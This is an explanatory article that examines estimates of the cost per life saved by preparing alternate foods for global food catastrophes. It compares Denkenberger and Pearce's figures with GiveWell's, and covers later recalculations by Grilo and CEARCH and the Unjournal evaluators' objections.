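GiveWell's estimates have since risen, partly because of inflation. For grants made between 2022 and 2024, the average cost per life saved ranges from 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements to 5,500 dollars for mosquito nets (GiveWell 2021, updated November 2025).

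The evidence behind the two sets of figures is very different. GiveWell can count the nets a charity delivers and the children who receive medicine. It estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives. In the planning calculation above, a single plan is expected to save more than six times as many lives for less than 0.5% of the money.

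GiveWell also tries to account for the chance that its grants replace money from governments or other donors. The 2016 calculation does not, although governments might eventually pay for the same preparation.

Another difference is that GiveWell estimates what particular grants would achieve, while Denkenberger and Pearce estimated the average for each whole step. GiveWell does this because additional money often does less good than the average. In March 2024, for example, it expected a malaria program to save lives for about $3,500 each in Borno, Nigeria, but $6,500 each in Togo. Denkenberger argued in *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?* that a small budget would do better than the average because it could go to the most cost-effective activities first. This is plausible for research, which consists of many separate experiments, but less so for a plan, because a small part of a plan may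 be useless on its own.

These differences are a reason to distrust the exact ratio, but the gap is large. Planning is estimated to cost 2.50 dollars per life saved, and the estimate of expected lives saved would have to be about 1,400 times too high for planning to cost as much per life as vitamin A supplements.

Training is much less clearly a bargain. Its median of 6,000 dollars is slightly above GiveWell's current range, and its upper bound is more than a hundred times higher. Denkenberger and Pearce concluded that at least some training was probably worthwhile. Some forms, such as public announcements or recorded lessons to broadcast after a catastrophe, could cost far less than the package in the model. Denkenberger and Pearce also expected diminishing returns from training people in advance, because stored food would allow some time to teach them after the catastrophe.

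Denkenberger and Pearce call their results exceptionally conservative because they leave out the lives that alternate foods could save today, without any catastrophe. But Denkenberger wrote in replies to *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?* that he did not generally expect alternate foods to be cheaper than grain is now, except possibly sugar made from crop residues. Foods no cheaper than grain would do little for people who cannot afford grain, so this omission probably matters less than the paper suggests.

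### Putting a value on each life

For the four measures that depend on the value of a life, Denkenberger and Pearce valued a life at $3,000 to $3 million, with a median of about $100,000. The lower end is GiveWell's cost of saving a life, which they acknowledge differs from the value of a life. The upper end is within the range of $1 million to $10 million used in rich countries.

As a check, Denkenberger and Pearce cited a study that put the value of a life at 100 to 200 times a country's yearly output per person. For someone living on a dollar a day, that would be roughly $50,000.

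The resulting benefits are 30 to 500,000 times the cost for planning, 20 to 400,000 times for research, and 20 to 700,000 times for development. For training, they are 0.02 to 500 times the cost, so training may not recover what is spent on it. The value of a life is the most important input for these ratios because its highest estimate is a thousand times its lowest.

The payback time for planning is between about ten minutes and four months. This is how long it would take for the *expected* benefits to equal the cost.

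A table in the paper also shows how the results change with the death toll and the value of a life. Its caption describes the figures as the cost per life saved by planning, but they are the plan's net present value (its benefits minus its cost). This rises from $20 billion if the catastrophe would kill 20 million people to $2 trillion if it would kill 2 billion.

### The cost of delay

In *Saving expected lives at $10 apiece?*, Denkenberger wrote that the number of expected lives lost with each day of delay convinced him to give a significant part of his own money. The paper puts this number at 10 to 40,000 lives a day in the results section, but at 100 to 40,000 in the abstract and conclusion. Recalculating from the stated inputs gives a lower end of about 130, so the 10 is probably a slip.

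The abstract also describes the figure as the loss from delaying planning, research and development, but the calculation includes training. Without training, the average gain in the chance of success and the daily loss would both be about half as large.

The calculation of the daily loss from delay multiplies the yearly expected deaths by the gain in the chance of success and divides by 365. But if a plan stays useful for ten years, finishing it a year late also makes it expire a year later, so the delay shifts the period of protection without shortening it. The full daily loss applies only if people would keep renewing the preparation once it existed.

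All four steps together would save between 1 million and 300 million expected lives. Denkenberger and Pearce do not say what period this covers, but dividing the upper figure by the daily one implies about 20 years, twice the horizon they used for training.

### The cost per American life

The upper bound of 20,000 dollars per life in Denkenberger and Pearce's 2017 paper on the United States is 50 times the global upper bound. Much of the difference comes from the scenario, since the sun-blocking catastrophe in the American paper is far less likely than the 10% shortfall in the global estimate. Fewer people are also at risk. According to ALLFED's summary of the American paper, a full-scale nuclear war could lead to about 100 million deaths in the United States, compared with the global average of 500 million in the 2016 calculation.

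A cost of 20,000 dollars per life would be several times GiveWell's current figures, so a donor who values all lives equally could do better by funding mosquito nets. Denkenberger and Pearce instead compare it with the millions of dollars typically paid to save an American life. The figure leaves out people in other countries. Much of the same research would help feed them too, so counting them would lower the cost per life.

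## Later recalculations and the replies to them

In 2023 Vasco Grilo applied the 2016 paper's costs and chances of success to a different danger, counting only the people who would starve because a large nuclear war had cooled the climate. Grilo was a contractor for ALLFED at the time but did the analysis independently and published it as a forum post. Grilo estimated that planning, research and development together would cost $28.70 per life saved, compared with a few dollars in the 2016 calculation.

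### Counting only nuclear famine

Grilo started from forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. The users gave a 32 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. From their forecasts of escalation, Grilo derived a 10 percent chance that this would lead to a large war, one with at least 1,070 detonations. Grilo therefore put the chance of a large war before 2050 at 3.3 percent. Grilo expected such a war to put 22 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the cooling to starve 4.4 percent of the world's population, or 392 million people. Multiplying those deaths by the chance of a large war and dividing by the 26 years to 2050 gives 496,000 expected deaths a year.

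| | 2016 paper | Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe per year | 1.13% | 0.13% |
| Average deaths if it happens | 500 million | 392 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 5.65 million | 0.5 million |
| Cost per life for planning, research and development together | about $2.25 | $28.70 |

The $2.25 comes from adding up the expected lives and the median costs of the three steps. Replacing only Grilo's death figure with the 2016 one lowers the $28.70 to about $2.50, so the number of deaths accounts for nearly all of the gap. Most of the rest arises because Grilo counted each person saved as 0.825 of a life, on the grounds that the average survivor would have fewer healthy years left than a child saved by one of GiveWell's charities.

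Grilo's average death toll is only about a fifth lower than the 2016 figure. The probability is nine times lower because Grilo counted only nuclear war, leaving out volcanoes, bad weather and every other cause. The result is therefore an estimate of the value of preparing for nuclear war, not a correction of the 2016 death toll, and lives saved in other food crises would be additional. Grilo also kept the 2016 chances of success, although feeding everyone would probably be harder after a large nuclear war than after a 10% shortfall.

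Grilo gave equal weight to the two sides of the soot dispute. Siding entirely with Toon's group would lower the estimated cost to about $3.50 per life, and siding with Reisner's would raise it to about $240.

Grilo's figure of $31.20 per life for research alone is too low. Grilo credits research with the whole 11.3 percent chance of success that Denkenberger and Pearce gave for a plan and research together, but counts only the cost of the research. Research alone adds about 7.5 percentage points, which would make the cost about $47 per life. Keeping the 11.3 percent and adding the cost of the plan would give about $36 per life for the two together.

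### Lost trade and collapse

Denkenberger replied that Grilo's soot figure was similar to his own for a full-scale war, but that Grilo's estimate of deaths was too low. Grilo had assumed that countries would keep trading food, that people would eat the grain now fed to animals, and that households would waste nothing. Denkenberger expected the cooling to disrupt food trade, since it would hit the countries outside the war that grow most of the world's food. Trade in fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and fuel could fail too, and law and order might break down. If people had to go back to foraging, about 99.9 percent would die. Taking these possibilities together, he thought average mortality without much preparation could be 25 percent.

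The 25 percent figure is almost six times Grilo's, and that change alone would cut the cost to about $5 per life. Grilo answered that 25 percent was roughly what the crop and climate models gave if nobody adapted, and that alternate foods would save no one in such a world. Denkenberger replied that preparation would make a breakdown less likely.

He may be right, but neither of them estimated the size of this effect. Without it, the chance of success at 25 percent mortality would probably be lower than the one Grilo used.

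Grilo and Denkenberger also disagreed about smaller amounts of soot. Grilo assumed the cooling would kill nobody if less than 11.3 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. Denkenberger pointed out that people already die of undernutrition, so any loss of food would kill more of them. Grilo calculated that the total would nearly double if deaths rose in a straight line from zero, but thought a more realistic curve would change it very little. Denkenberger thought the difference could still be a factor of two or three.

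### How large a cut does the optimizer's curse justify?

Grilo did not believe the figure of $28.70 per life. The 2016 inputs looked very optimistic to Grilo, who guessed that the true cost-effectiveness was a hundred times lower. This would put the cost at about $2,900 per life, not far from the $5,000 that Grilo used for GiveWell's top charities. Grilo added that this guess was not resilient, meaning that new evidence could easily change it.

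The argument for the cut came from CEARCH, which also applies it to its own results. In CEARCH's experience, estimates of cost-effectiveness fall when someone studies a cause more deeply. The optimizer's curse is a theoretical reason to expect this. If a donor compares many uncertain estimates and picks the best, the chosen option is probably good, but its estimate is probably also too high because of chance error, so its true value is likely to be lower.

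How much lower depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between interventions. Suppose that both follow lognormal distributions, that the logarithms of the real differences have a standard deviation of τ, and that those of the errors have a standard deviation of σ. If an intervention looks A times as good as a typical one, the best guess is that it is really A^w times as good, where

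w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

At $28.70 per life, alternate foods look 174 times as good as a charity that saves lives for $5,000. If that charity stands for the typical intervention, the formula gives these results:

| Size of errors (σ) compared with real differences (τ) | Cut in cost-effectiveness | Cost per life after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 3-fold | $80 |
| Equal | 13-fold | $380 |
| Twice as large | 62-fold | $1,800 |
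| Three times as large | 104-fold | $3,000 |

A hundredfold cut is right only if the errors are about three times as large as the real differences. The errors might be that large, since so little evidence supports the chances of success, but the optimizer's curse does not show that they are. The cuts would also be larger if the typical intervention were worse than GiveWell's top charities, which it may well be.

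Denkenberger predicted in 2017 that his cost-effectiveness estimates would improve over time. He acknowledged that GiveWell's had worsened, but said that he had made many conservative assumptions and kept finding more catastrophes in which the foods would help.

### A second opinion on the effect of research

CEARCH's 2023 model provides a rough check on the size of the cut, because it estimates the effect of preparation separately. It covers a 23-million-dollar pilot study of one food, such as seaweed or sugar from plant matter, intended to find the bottlenecks in expanding production quickly. CEARCH allowed for several reasons the food might go unused in a catastrophe, including damaged infrastructure, politics and economic collapse. It concluded that the pilot would reduce famine deaths after a severe loss of sunlight by 0.66 percent, or about 16 million people.

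| | Reduction in deaths | Cost | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research step, 2016 | 7.5 points | $32 million | 0.23 points |
| Development step, 2016 | 15 points | $32 million | 0.47 points |
| CEARCH's pilot study | 0.66 points | $23 million | 0.03 points |
| Planning, research and development after Grilo's cut | 0.26 points | $69 million | 0.004 points |

The pilot study is about an eighth as cost-effective as the 2016 research step and about a sixteenth as cost-effective as the development step, which it resembles more closely. This suggests dividing the 2016 cost-effectiveness by around ten rather than a hundred. But CEARCH spent only three weeks on the project and relied heavily on subjective discounts, so its figure is only a second opinion. The figure also applies only to a severe loss of sunlight, not to a 10% shortfall.

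CEARCH put the yearly chance of the catastrophe at 0.025 percent and expected the benefits of the pilot to last about 17 years. On those assumptions, the pilot would save lives for roughly $390 each. When CEARCH also counted illness and economic losses, it rated the pilot 14 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity.

That average depends on a minority of very good outcomes. When CEARCH replaced its single numbers with distributions, it found a 53 percent chance that the pilot would be less cost-effective than a GiveWell charity and an 18 percent chance that it would be at least ten times as cost-effective. Grilo objected to how CEARCH had averaged the estimates of nuclear winter, and calculated that a better method would reduce the 14 to about 2.5.

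### Advocacy or research

In its 2024 report, CEARCH recommended policy advocacy instead. It estimated that a campaign costing about $1 million would avert 6,000 deaths on average, or one for every $170. When it also counted illness and economic losses, it estimated that the campaign was about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell charity.

The change followed from a different view of the danger. In 2023 CEARCH attributed over 95 percent of the threat to nuclear winter. By 2024 it considered volcanoes the main source of risk and thought most of the harm would come from cooling of 1 to 4°C. For cooling in that range, it expected trade, aid and redirected animal feed to save more lives than new foods.

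On average, the policy experts whom CEARCH surveyed gave two people working for five years a 25 percent chance of a significant breakthrough in one country. CEARCH admitted that there was little evidence about how much such a breakthrough would improve the response to a crisis. Its result therefore has the same weakness as the 2016 estimate for planning, which also depends on governments acting differently because someone prepared them.

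ALLFED replied that CEARCH had treated research as if it consisted only of pilot studies and field tests. ALLFED's research also covered nutrition, crop yields, production costs, prices and trade, and CEARCH had used some of this work in its analysis. ALLFED warned that advocates who rushed ahead without research might recommend measures that did not work or did harm. It saw no need to choose between research and policy work.

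CEARCH agreed that advocacy needed research behind it and conceded that it had perhaps taken ALLFED's theoretical work for granted. It still thought the next dollar should go to advocacy. The two positions are compatible, because research can be essential even when funding more of it is no longer the best use of money.

### The comparison with AI safety

Denkenberger also applied the approach to the long-term future. In 2017 he modeled a food catastrophe that causes civilization to collapse permanently, and compared the value of preventing this with that of work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The first dollar spent on alternate foods came out about 60 times as cost-effective as another dollar for AI safety. After 100 million dollars, the next dollar was only half as cost-effective.

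In 2018, in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, he added other ways a catastrophe could harm the future, such as making totalitarianism more likely. The two ratios rose to about 300 and 3. Several inputs came from a survey he sent to 31 researchers of global catastrophes. Seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. On average, they thought spending $100 million would reduce the long-term harm from 10% shortfalls by 25%. This is close to the 26% chance of success in the 2016 paper, but seven answers are too few to confirm it. The survey question was also about the distant future rather than lives saved.

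Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) developed these models into a journal article, *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. ALLFED's summary reports at least 84 percent confidence that alternate foods are more cost-effective than AI safety. This figure is the share of simulations with that result. It excludes the chance that the model itself is wrong, which the authors said significantly reduced their overall confidence.

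### What the evaluators objected to

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, chose the 2022 article, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, as its first subject. Three evaluators gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst whose criticisms apply most to the 2016 paper, gave the lowest rating.

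Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that 86 million dollars could prevent about 40 percent of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. To Bates, the sum seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and supplying the raw materials, and the model seemed to assume that distribution networks would survive. Denkenberger and colleagues answered that the figure covered only work before the disaster. They agreed that it was probably too low and wrote that they had since raised their estimate, but gave no new number. This concession applies to the 2016 paper because the costs came from it.

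Bates also questioned the economics of a 10% shortfall. Alternate foods can help people who cannot afford grain only if producers can make them for less than the high price of grain. In that case, producers would earn large profits during a crisis, so companies should be willing to develop the foods without charitable money. Bates recommended modeling supply and demand. Denkenberger and colleagues responded to selected criticisms, but not to this one.

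The objection is stronger on prices, where the 2016 paper contains no rebuttal, than on investment. Few companies would pay for a factory that might become profitable once in a century, especially if they expected governments to cap prices in an emergency.

Bates also objected that the 2022 article's model used eight survey responses, two of them from its authors, and took other important inputs from Denkenberger and Pearce's earlier papers. The 2022 result therefore does not independently support the 2016 estimate, which used no survey.

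Denkenberger and colleagues had reported that their conclusion would change only if three to five of the most important inputs were all at their pessimistic ends. Bates replied that this tested only values within the ranges they had chosen. A single input far outside its range could also reverse the result. The 2016 upper bound of 400 dollars also assumes that the inputs fall within their chosen ranges.

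Other objections matter less for the 2016 paper. Bates criticized the lack of a discount rate, but discounting makes little difference over a decade or two, although it makes a large difference over centuries. Bates also thought the authors should have compared alternate foods with doing nothing rather than with AI safety, but the 2016 paper did compare them with doing nothing.

Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, considered the links that three of the four authors had to ALLFED, which could gain from the conclusion. He thought that experts often evaluate work in which they have a stake, and that disclosing the stake was enough.

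### Evidence on scaling up

None of these recalculations measured the chance of success. That would require evidence on how quickly producers could expand, what the food would cost and whether governments would use it. CEARCH wrote in 2023 that people already knew how to make edible food from these sources, but that no one had piloted the rapid expansion of any of them. ALLFED replied in 2024 that seaweed and greenhouses were already cost-effective on a small scale, and that it was proposing experiments and pilot studies where useful.

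ALLFED's publications now include a growth-chamber experiment on crop yields under simulated nuclear winter and a calculation of cereal prices during a multi-year harvest failure, a subject the 2016 model left out. The experiment can show whether a crop survives the cold and dim light, but not whether farmers could obtain enough seed and plant it in time. In August 2025 ALLFED's research and policy teams published *It's Time to Consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, part of an effort to have governments include such failures in their national risk assessments. Doing so would be part of the planning step, and an exercise based on the governments' plans could test how quickly they would act.
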